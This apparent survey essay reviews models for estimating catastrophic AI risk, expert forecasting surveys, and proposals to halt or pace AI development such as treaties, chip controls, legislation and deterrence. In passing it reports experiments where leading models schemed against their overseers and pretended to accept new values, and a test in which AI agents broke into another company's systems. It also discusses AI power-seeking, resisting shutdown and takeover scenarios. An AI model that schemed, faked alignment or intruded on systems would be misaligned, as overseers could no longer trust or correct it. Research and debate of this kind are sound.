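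One reader who shares that doubt still prefers to muddle through. The reader argues that someone who saw the first industrial steam engines in 1712 might have guessed that the world was about to change, but could not have planned for aircraft, nuclear weapons or the internet. In the reader's view, a drastic attempt to control those changes would probably have made things worse. Whoever holds power now would also control a permanent safeguard built now, and the reader considers those people cruel and unenlightened. Raemon agrees that nobody can plan the whole route, and admits to having no plan for reaching a lasting safeguard that avoids muddling through entirely.

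## Probability models and expert surveys

Writers on catastrophic AI risk usually express uncertainty by discussing it or describing several scenarios. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) observes that they seldom build an explicit probability model, which makes their work hard to use for setting risk limits or comparing policies. Building one requires listing the ways humanity might survive, estimating how likely each is, and combining the estimates.

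*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) examines an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives only if at least one premise is false. The paper describes two ways each premise could fail and calls each one a survival story.

They consider the next few thousand years, a much longer period than most forecasts cover. By "destroy" they mean extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They exclude a world in which AI systems hold political power but leave people a good deal of freedom in their own lives. Many other writers would count that as an existential catastrophe.

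### Four layers of protection

| Layer | How humanity survives | Main challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful | Recent progress, and the talent and money behind it, suggest that AI will keep improving |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans research that would make AI extremely powerful | AI development is a race, so everyone has to stop together |
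| Alignment | Extremely powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity | Competition over resources and control gives AI systems reasons to fight humans |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable systems that aim to destroy humanity | Protection has to be almost perfect for thousands of years, and every safeguard can fail |

To protect humanity, a technical plateau has to stop AI well short of superintelligence, because millions of AI systems with roughly human ability, in charge of much of the economy and many weapons, might be enough to destroy us. Some people doubt that larger language models will ever learn to plan, or expect developers to run out of human writing to train them on. Cappelen and colleagues reply that such obstacles may slow AI for decades, but that the plateau has to last for millennia.

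The cultural plateau is a permanent version of the worldwide halt that MIRI wants. The philosophers think one of the most plausible routes to it is a warning shot, an accident that persuades people to restrict AI. Small accidents are likely but persuade few people, while an accident that killed half of humanity would surely persuade the survivors but is much less likely. People would also have to blame the AI itself, not its operators, and doubt that a small repair would fix the problem.

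An AI counts as aligned here if it has no reason to destroy humanity, which is a weaker standard than most of the debate uses. Such an AI might care only about obscure mathematics, or leave Earth to explore space. But companies want AI workers that will advance their interests against competitors'. Even an AI with harmless goals needs resources, and it may resist people who try to control it. If an indifferent AI did leave Earth, companies would build another that they could use.

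Oversight can fail because a person watching the AI may miss something or a shutdown switch may not work. Better AI could help people build better safeguards, but the philosophers expect new abilities to get ahead of the safeguards at times. Humanity would have to be lucky in each of those periods, as in Raemon's account of repeated luck. Developers also have a reason to build a more powerful system whenever one proves safe.

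### Multiplying the chances of failure

Humanity is doomed in this model only if all four layers fail. With T, C, A and O for the layers in the order of the table, the formula is:

P(doom) = P(T fails) × P(C fails | T fails) × P(A fails | T and C fail) × P(O fails | T, C and A fail)

The vertical bar means "given that". Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four weighted coins. Humanity survives as soon as one lands heads, and tosses the next coin only if the last one landed tails.

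The philosophers calculate the result for five imaginary forecasters. The last column below adds a calculation that sets the chance of a ban to zero and keeps the other three estimates the same.

| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Doom | Doom if a ban is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% | 73% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% | 68% |
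| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% | 27% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% | 12.5% |
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

For the alignment fan, the chance of doom is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 21.6%. Making a lasting ban 10 percentage points more likely would lower that figure by 2.7 points. The same change would lower the cultural plateau fan's figure by 6.8 points, because this forecaster expects less from the other layers. A ban counts as a success only if it protects humanity for thousands of years, so a twenty-year halt would help in the model only by improving the odds for alignment or oversight, if researchers used the time well.

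MIRI puts the chance of doom above 90% without an aggressive policy response, which is more pessimistic than any of these estimates. To reach 90% without a ban, someone would have to give each of the other three layers about a 3.5% chance of preventing doom.

The published paper has some numerical slips. It says that a forecaster who gives each layer a 5% to 25% chance of succeeding should put the probability of doom between roughly 24% and 81%, but the low end should be about 32% (0.75⁴). It also says that the strong optimist thinks survival is 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does, but that is the ratio between their estimates of doom. Their survival estimates, 99.99% and 34%, differ by a factor of about three.

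The philosophers think strong optimism is unreasonable and conclude that the chance of doom is significant, for example at least 5%. They argue that avoiding this conclusion takes a lot of confidence. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance must still give alignment and oversight a combined chance of at least 75% to keep doom to 5% or less. A 50% chance for each of those two layers would be enough, and giving each of the four layers about 53% also keeps doom below 5%. These chances are modest for layers considered separately, but harder to defend as estimates of whether a layer will work after the earlier ones have failed.

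### Why one failure makes the next more likely

Suppose the world is equally likely to be easy, where each layer has a 90% chance of success, or hard, where each has a 10% chance. Each layer then starts with a 50% chance of success, so a careless forecaster might enter 50% for every layer in the formula and get 6.25%.

But if the first layer fails, the world is probably hard. A failure is nine times as likely in a hard world as in an easy one, so the chance that the world is hard rises from 50% to 90%. The chance that the second layer works is then 0.9 × 10% plus 0.1 × 90%, or 18%. Each further failure makes a hard world more likely still:

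| Layer | Chance that the world is hard, after the earlier failures | Chance that this layer works |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% |
| Second | 90% | 18% |
| Third | 99% | 11% |
| Fourth | 99.9% | 10% |

The chance that all four fail is 33%, the average of 0.01% in the easy world and 66% in the hard one. This is more than five times the careless answer. The formula is correct in both cases, provided the forecaster uses the conditional chances it requires.

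The layers could fail together for several reasons. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems in conflict with humanity would be both misaligned and harder to oversee. A very fast takeoff would leave little time for alignment research, oversight or a treaty. However, the failure of one layer could also help another succeed. If the technical plateau fails, people will see what powerful AI can do, which might make a ban more likely.

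One layer's success can also weaken another. The philosophers imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because no disaster occurs, governments let development continue, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They suggest that people who hope for a ban should prepare to use an accident to build support for one, a strategy they call accident leveraging.

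The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh objects on moral grounds that a regulator who kept safety rules weak in the hope of a useful accident would be using the accident's victims as a mere means to protect everyone else. Cappelen and colleagues reply that they want people to make good use of accidents, not to cause or allow them. But in their original paper they say that supporters of accident leveraging may have reason to prefer rules that make companies pay after an accident over licences that prevent more accidents. Vredenburgh's concern applies to that advice even if nobody intends harm.

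Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred suggest that unrest caused by rapid automation might build support for a ban, as an accident might. Cappelen and colleagues doubt it, partly because angry workers in the United States have little influence over Chinese policy. Rapid automation could also make a ban harder to carry out by making countries more dependent on AI.

Methods within a single layer can also share weaknesses. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each have a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail under the same conditions, that chance is 10%, the same as with a single technique.

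Dung and Mai checked seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as a sudden jump in AI's abilities or developers refusing to accept higher costs or worse performance for the sake of safety. They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these weaknesses, though with notable variation. Their analysis is theoretical and doesn't measure how often the techniques would fail together.

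They think researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one with familiar weaknesses. For example, suppose an existing technique fails 10% of the time. Adding a second that fails 5% of the time, but only when the first also fails, leaves a 5% chance that both fail. Adding one that fails 20% of the time, but for unrelated reasons, leaves a 2% chance.

In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) argues that even a forecaster with no information should give doom a higher probability than one might first suggest, because of how the layers relate to each other. For example, suppose someone thinks the four layers have the same chance of success, but treats every value from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Each layer then has a 50% chance of success on average, yet the average chance of doom is 20%.

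### Whether alignment deserves better odds

In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) accepts the four stories as a useful classification but thinks the philosophers' challenges to alignment are weak. The philosophers argued that AI systems will promote some people's interests over others' and so come into conflict with humans. Svarc points out that countries do this all the time. Anyone trying to show that countries will destroy humanity would have to explain how, perhaps by describing their nuclear weapons and who is likely to control them, and Svarc wants the same kind of explanation for AI.

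Like MIRI, the philosophers expect AI systems to seek power because power helps with almost any goal, an idea called instrumental convergence. Svarc replies that this doesn't show how much power AI systems will seek or what they would give up to get it. A father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but pursuing more is not always in his interest. A future AI might also want to defer to humans or avoid violence. The pessimistic argument needs the stronger claim that, for a wide range of plausible goals, an AI's best option overall is to seek power even if this destroys humanity.

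Svarc finds the experimental evidence thin as well. One of the philosophers' sources describes a model that learned an unintended goal from correct feedback and, as a result, asked an unnecessary question before doing a sum. The researchers had designed many of their examples to go wrong, and said that one can infer little from these about how often the problem arises in practice. The philosophers also cited a list from the AI company DeepMind of almost a hundred alignment failures, about half of which predate the training method they were criticising.

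Cappelen and colleagues say they gave reasons to lower the estimated chance that alignment succeeds, not proof that it will fail. They think the comparison with countries fails because countries deter each other, whereas humans may be unable to threaten a superintelligence. AI systems may also face hostile conditions, with people constantly replacing them and taking what they produce, which would give them more reason to seek power. They also cite newer experiments in which leading models schemed against their overseers and pretended to have accepted new values.

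The point about deterrence answers the comparison with countries well. It shows that a superintelligence might get away with destroying humanity, but Svarc's main question is why it would want to. The newer experiments are more relevant to motive than a model asking an unnecessary question, although they don't show that a powerful AI would want humans dead.

Disagreement about the chance of alignment can by itself decide whether the estimated chance of doom is above 5%. If the alignment fan raised the chance of alignment from 50% to 90%, their estimate of doom would fall from 21.6% to 4.3%. With the same 90% figure, the moderate optimist's estimate would fall from 6.25% to 1.25%, and that of the cultural plateau fan, who gives oversight only a 10% chance, would fall from 47.9% to about 6%.

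### Harm that builds up slowly

Vredenburgh objects that the model fits sudden disasters better than gradual ones. She borrows a distinction from the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh between decisive risks, such as nuclear war, and accumulative risks, such as financial crises. Before a financial crisis, banks may reduce their cash reserves for years without obvious harm, because a bank in trouble can borrow from other banks. Eventually reserves are so low that one shock spreads through the whole system.

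AI could weaken politics, the economy and the armed forces in a similar way as they come to depend on it and on each other. This could happen even if no single AI were very capable, so the danger might remain after scientists hit a technical plateau. The model would then classify humanity as safe too early.

Accidents are also less likely to prompt a ban in time, because such a system can absorb shocks until shortly before it collapses. Vredenburgh suggests that governments test how well society would cope with sudden failures, much as central banks stress-test commercial banks.

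Cappelen and colleagues answer that their definition already covers this case. If fairly weak AI drove humanity to extinction over several centuries, it would have been powerful enough to destroy humanity, so there would have been no technical plateau in their sense. This definition keeps the formula correct but makes the first layer less likely to succeed. Someone who gives that layer 50% because they expect AI progress to stall is estimating the wrong thing, since progress could stall at a level that is still dangerous. If the moderate optimist lowered the first estimate to 20% for this reason, the probability of doom would rise from 6.25% to 10%.

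Vredenburgh would also count a future in which people survive with a terrible quality of life. The philosophers accept that they left this out, but doubt that including it would change their estimate much. They ask why AI systems that competed with humans for resources would leave people just enough to survive. One possible answer is that systems that cared only slightly about people might keep them alive without making their lives good.

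### Stories missing from the list

The formula gives the chance that four particular routes fail. Dung (2025) points out in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* that humanity might survive by some other route. For example, there might be many superintelligent systems, most of them misaligned, but none able to take over because the others would stop it. Humans have similarly avoided destroying themselves because no one person is powerful enough to do it and a large group would find it hard to organise.

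Adding a fifth layer called "anything else" would complete the list, but nobody can properly estimate the chance of scenarios they haven't thought of. Dung therefore treats the result as an upper bound, meaning the true chance of doom is probably lower.

Cappelen and colleagues are happy in principle to add a story about many AI systems, but warn that it might not help much. The systems might fight each other instead of bargaining, and it might be easy for a misaligned one to destroy humanity even with aligned ones around. If the new story had a 20% chance of coming true after the other four failed, the alignment fan's estimate of doom would fall from 21.6% to 17.3%.

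They also doubt that the list leaves out much, and compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party, where illness, a better party and the lack of a babysitter cover most of the reasons to stay away. The comparison favours their model, because people know from experience why guests miss parties, but nobody has watched a civilisation develop superintelligence.

The result is also an upper bound only if the four estimates are not too optimistic. In the easy-or-hard example, the forecaster who put 50% for each of the four estimates got 6.25% when the right answer was 33%. A missing story could lower the 33%, but the right answer might easily stay above 6.25%.

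### A chain of premises, or many ways to fail

The older method is to list the steps that lead to catastrophe. The best-known example is a 2022 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. Carlsmith estimated the chance of catastrophe by 2070 from six premises, each conditional on the ones before it:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan and act strategically at a high level (65%).
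2. People have strong incentives to build and use them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build aligned systems than misaligned ones that are still attractive to use (40%).
4. Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do great damage (65%).
5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost nearly all its power (40%).
6. The loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying these gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised the estimate to more than 10%.

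Dung calls a chain like this a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe, because catastrophe may also happen in other ways, such as through deliberate misuse. A list of survival stories gives an upper bound, since it leaves out some ways to survive. Dung recommends using both. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong. The comparison is useful only if both cover the same outcome and period, but Carlsmith's chain ends in 2070, while the four layers have to last for thousands of years.

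Despite this contrast, both methods multiply several probabilities to get the chance of doom. Carlsmith's figures can also be read as survival stories, with roughly a 35% chance that the technology doesn't arrive, then 20% that people lack strong reasons to use it, 74% that no misaligned system does great damage, and 60% that people stop the damage from spreading. Carlsmith's result is much lower mainly because Carlsmith was more hopeful about alignment than the alignment fan.

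In Carlsmith's chain, ruin is conjunctive, meaning that several things all have to happen to produce it. Nate Soares of MIRI thinks ruin is disjunctive, meaning that any one of several things is enough. In a 2022 post, *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, he argues that survival requires the state of the world, the technical work and the behaviour of the organisation building the AI all to be good enough, so a failure in any of them could be fatal.

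Framing can change the result a great deal. Suppose someone finds each of six claims fairly plausible and gives each 80%, for a product of 26%. If the claims are steps towards catastrophe, 26% is the chance of doom. If they are things that humanity must get right, 26% is the chance of survival, which puts the chance of doom at 74%. With ten claims at 80% each, the chance of doom is either 11% or 89%.

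A perfectly consistent forecaster would get the same answer both ways. But people tend to give moderate probabilities to any claim that sounds reasonable, so whoever writes the list has a lot of influence over the result. As the discussion of convenient assumptions showed, a long list can make almost anything look unlikely.

The choice between frames should depend on which steps are necessary. Soares's argument is strong if nothing can make up for a failure in one area, but weaker if a government can stop a careless company or good oversight can contain a badly aligned AI. The four-layer model assumes such rescues are possible, since one working layer is always enough. Its structure therefore favors survival more than Soares's does, even though it was designed to make optimists defend their assumptions.

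### What surveys of experts add

Cappelen and colleagues say their estimates fit well with surveys of people who work on AI. The largest survey they could mean is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and others at the research group AI Impacts. A total of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal answered at least part of it in October 2023. Most people invited did not respond, and those who did may have held stronger views.

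The survey asked different groups of respondents slightly different questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

| What the question asked about | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing this outcome | 5% | 16% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing this outcome | 10% | 19% |

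The question about losing control covers only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome, so its answers should be no higher than those to the general question, but its median was twice as high. Naming a specific cause may have made the danger easier to imagine, though the gap may also reflect that different people answered each question. The means are far above the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers.

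The survey therefore agrees only loosely with the four-layer model. A median of 5% happens to match the philosophers' "at least 5%", but the survey covers a broader outcome and, in one version, a much shorter period. The philosophers also chose the model's inputs as illustrations, so a match with the survey doesn't confirm them.

Surveys can be out of date by the time they are published. AI Impacts published a newer survey in September 2026, but researchers had answered it in December 2024, so it can't reflect anything they learned in the following 21 months.

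Knowing how to build AI may not make someone good at forecasting its effects. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with both subject experts and "superforecasters", people with very accurate records on earlier forecasting questions. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. For AI killing more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, the medians were 12% and 2.1%. The superforecasters had built their records on questions that resolved within a few years, and nobody knows how well that skill carries over to forecasts about the rest of the century.

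To find out why such people disagree, the institute chose 22 participants from opposite ends of the debate for its 2024 report *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* and had them discuss the question for several weeks. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group, most of them superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other. The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown, but the participants expected the answer to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point.

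The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing. Part of the disagreement therefore seems to be about how soon serious harm could come. But the question covered much more than existential catastrophe, so the sceptics' 30% is not their estimate of the long-run chance of extinction.

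*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* suggests why more evidence may not bring pessimists and their critics much closer to agreement. Evidence changes the odds of a theory only to the extent that rival theories predict it differently. Suppose a new experimental result is 1.1 times as likely if the pessimists are right as if they are wrong. Someone who gave the pessimists a 1% chance of being right should move to about 1.1%, and someone who gave them 90% should move to about 91%. Both have reasoned correctly, and they still disagree almost as much as before. This would change if researchers found a test for which the two sides predicted very different results.

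None of the risk questions above separates the risk with a worldwide halt from the risk without one, so the answers are little evidence about whether survival requires a halt. Suppose a lasting halt would remove the danger. A researcher who sees a 50% chance of such a halt, and a 20% chance of catastrophe without it, would put the overall risk at 10%. So would a researcher who expects no halt and thinks the risk is 10%. Yet compared with no halt at all, a guaranteed halt would lower the risk by 20 percentage points on the first researcher's estimates and by 10 on the second's.

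A single percentage also doesn't show how much someone knows. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends replacing it with two numbers, belief and plausibility. Belief measures how strongly the evidence supports an outcome, and plausibility measures how far the evidence leaves the outcome open. If 10% of the weight of the evidence pointed to catastrophe, 30% pointed to survival and 60% fitted either, belief in catastrophe would be 10% and its plausibility 70%. With an ordinary probability, the forecaster would have to divide the undecided 60% between the two outcomes. People would still have to judge how much weight to give each piece of evidence, and a pessimist and a sceptic might disagree about that too.

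## Proposed halts and historical precedents

The chance that a worldwide ban would work depends partly on whether governments could enforce it. Several groups have published proposals detailed enough to evaluate, including rules for who counts the chips and what happens to countries that violate the ban. Others have proposed slowing AI development without stopping it.

### MIRI's draft treaty

The most complete proposal comes from MIRI's own governance team. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would limit the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in a training run.

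| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The coalition must approve and monitor it |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |

The upper limit on training runs is low enough that nobody could repeat even DeepSeek-R1's, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to produce a Chinese model released in early 2025. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how large a run has to be to produce a dangerous system.

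Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors could count. The coalition would look for existing chips through sales records, power use, intelligence work, whistleblowers and surprise inspections, and would track new ones from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. The H100 is a standard Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, 16 would take about two years to reach the upper limit for a training run.

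That margin would shrink quickly if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. After five years at that rate, the same 16 chips could match the two-year run in three days. The treaty would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers.

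The research ban is the hardest part to enforce, because researchers can come up with new ideas without using much electricity. But they usually need large experiments to find out whether an idea works, and the limits on chips would restrict those experiments.

A country that refused to join would face export controls and sanctions. If it still tried to build superintelligence, members could use other means to disrupt the work. The halt would last until alignment researchers had years of proven success and experts agreed that their methods worked, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but want an agreement that can last longer if the problem proves hard. They also admit that leaders might have to choose between accepting the risk of a rival's secret project and abandoning the treaty.

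They thought that the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in 2025, but that delay could weaken it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) gives one reason, which is that limits on training do little about a dangerous model that already exists, so governments have to control who runs it.

### Chips that can't train

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a "hardwired pause". Factories would stop making chips that can both train and run AI models, and would instead make inference-only chips, which can run finished models but not train new ones.

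Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher and one of the report's authors, explained in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, published in Nautilus, that these chips would restrict certain operations that training requires. Some could have an approved model built permanently into their circuits. Companies already make chips of this kind, but new models soon make them obsolete. Three of the report's authors point out in Mint that a pause would remove that drawback.

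Until inference-only chips replaced the existing chips, governments would have to register the existing ones and check that nobody was training on them. William Fithian, a statistician who also worked on the report, expects most owners to be easy to find, because businesses declare expensive equipment to reduce their taxes. He estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its leading model, on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months. A secret project with 1,000 chips would need 33 to 50 years to do the same computation.

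New chips would be easier to control than old ones. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing them, and it relies on mirrors from a single German firm. *We need a hardware moratorium now* also favours controlling production, because data centres are easy to hide and chip factories are not. Fithian disagrees that data centres are easy to hide, at least those as large as Astra's. Both could be right, since small data centres are much easier to hide but much less useful for training.

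According to the proposal, the pause could last a decade or more. The proposal assumes that the United States and China both want it, provided each can check that the other is complying. The main penalty for cheating would be that the other side resumed training too, so a government tempted to cheat would have to weigh a temporary lead against the return of the race. This penalty would be a weaker deterrent to a government that expects to win the race.

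Both the hardwired pause and MIRI's treaty would let people keep using existing models. The pause could also let some internationally supervised centres do openly declared research on training-capable chips, whereas the treaty would ban any research that makes general AI more capable. This should make the pause easier to accept, but could give people more room to discover cheaper ways to train AI.

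### A ban in American law

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) in September 2026. The version in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying an AI that exceeds human abilities "across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules and a process for reviewing models.

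The department would monitor the most advanced systems throughout their lifecycle, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as resisting shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

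Superintelligence is hard to define. An earlier summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that merely "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks, a description some people might apply to existing models. The later wording is narrower, but developers often learn what a model can do only after they have built it. People could then destroy a superintelligence only if it let them, which the pessimists don't expect. A limit on computing is cruder, but inspectors can apply it before training begins.

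The temporary pause would cover part of this gap, but only until the department had written its rules. The bill would also bind only people subject to American law. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The bill would make it American policy to seek agreements with other countries, but those countries could refuse.

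Some people who build AI support the ban. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, called existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present course, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would restrict companies much less. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes it as mainly a national version of state laws on safety plans and incident reports, with new emergency powers to shut systems down. It would permanently override the states' rules, and it sets no maximum level of catastrophic risk.

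### Deterrence by sabotage

Countries might halt without an agreement if they were afraid to go ahead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They model it on mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other.

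Under this arrangement, no state may seek sole control of the most powerful AI. States would spy on each other, and if one seemed close to dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, first in secret or with cyberattacks, and if necessary by attacking its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is already close to how things stand, because data centres are easy to damage. To make the arrangement more stable, they suggest that states build data centres away from cities and make clear in advance how they would escalate. They also propose strict controls on chips to keep dangerous AI from terrorists.

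The great advantage of deterrence is that rivals need not trust each other or sign anything. But a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually and much of the progress happens inside companies. A government may therefore start a war over a harmless project, or act too late to stop a dangerous one. Acting too late is more likely if, as *AI breakout time* argues, each new model helps researchers build the next one faster. The more advanced AI is when countries set a limit, the less time they would have to stop someone who exceeds it.

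Deterrence would also do little if two states advanced at the same speed, each reassured that the other was not ahead, because both could build an unaligned superintelligence. Deterrence would last only as long as each side could damage the other's projects.

MIRI's approach relies less on force, which would be a last resort for enforcing an agreed rule. Yudkowsky wrote in *TIME* in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. With an agreed rule, everyone would at least know what counts as a violation, but a country that never signed might still see an airstrike as an act of war.

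### Amodei's speed limit

The head of one of the leading AI companies has proposed something milder. In September 2026, Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He was worried that AI was helping to build its own successors, and that OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* summarises his plan:

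1. Companies give independent evaluators the same kind of access that employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with China, while keeping advanced chips out of Chinese hands.

He hoped to gain an extra year or two before AI became critically powerful. In June, two of his colleagues at Anthropic, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, had gone further and called for a globally coordinated agreement to pause or at least slow the development of new models, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

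By the end of November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) was calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei thought that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits would be great, and that people could build it safely. His concern about authoritarian states is a good argument against an American pause, but it applies to the treaty and the hardwired pause only if China would refuse or cheat, because both require China to stop too. The pessimists mainly disagree with him about whether people can build AI safely.

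Amodei proposed a law, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes most fully. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and regulators could block training or release. He prefers limits based on what models can do to limits on computing power. A company could not go past a given level of ability until its safety measures had improved to match, but he did not suggest where the levels should be.

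The most specific proposal is a limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human involvement. For 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model, a company could not use it to develop the next one, except for safety work. A government agency could extend the wait. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, quotes the CEO comparing the limit to a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the reaction. Anthropic adopted its own wait of only 14 days.

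Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticizes this harshly. He compares AI developers to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and thinks Anthropic is offering to slow to 85. He supposes that AI might need six more generations once it starts to improve itself. In that case, the 14-day wait in Anthropic's own rule would add 12 weeks in total, while the proposed law's wait of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, close to the extra time Amodei originally wanted. The criticism is therefore much stronger against Anthropic's rule than against the law.

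Even the longer wait would not stop research, because it would delay only the additional help from the newest model. People would continue with help from older models, which already make a large difference. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

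### Plans for different levels of political will

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that the best plan depends on how much governments and companies are willing to do. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), he estimates the risk of an AI takeover at each level of will, and how likely each level is:

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Chance of this much will | Risk of AI takeover |
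|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments make a strong international agreement and slow down for perhaps ten years | 5% | 7% |
| B | The US government secures a lead that leaves one to three years for safety work | 10% | 13% |
| C | The leading company spends a lead of a few months on safety | 25% | 20% |
| D | Only a small group inside the leading company takes the problem seriously | 45% | 45% |

He assigns the remaining 15% probability to a world without even that small group, where he puts the risk at 75%. Weighting the risk in each scenario by that scenario's probability gives an overall risk of about 38%.

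Greenblatt gives humanity a 55% chance of avoiding a takeover under Plan D, and estimates that moving to Plan B would cut the risk by 32 percentage points and moving to Plan A by 38. On these figures, most of the gain would come from giving safety researchers a few years, and a worldwide agreement would add a little more. These are one person's judgements, but they show that it is possible to take the danger very seriously without thinking that survival requires a drastic step. Someone who thinks alignment needs several generations of research would see little difference between B and D.

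The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four options. The first is a temporary pause on training, during which companies would have to use all their computing power to run existing models for customers. The pause would be simple to enforce and would last until regulators had rules that let training resume.

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are not sure that slowing AI development is worth the downsides. They want the American government to prepare for a slowdown anyway, by deciding what level of automated AI research would be dangerous and by paying for technology to verify agreements. They argue that governments will not be able to slow development well if they wait to prepare until a slowdown is needed.

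### What earlier restraints depended on

Supporters of a halt often cite nuclear weapons as a precedent. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them within about a decade. Nine have them today. This is partly because of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, and partly because bomb fuel is physically difficult to make and the United States and the Soviet Union offered their allies protection.

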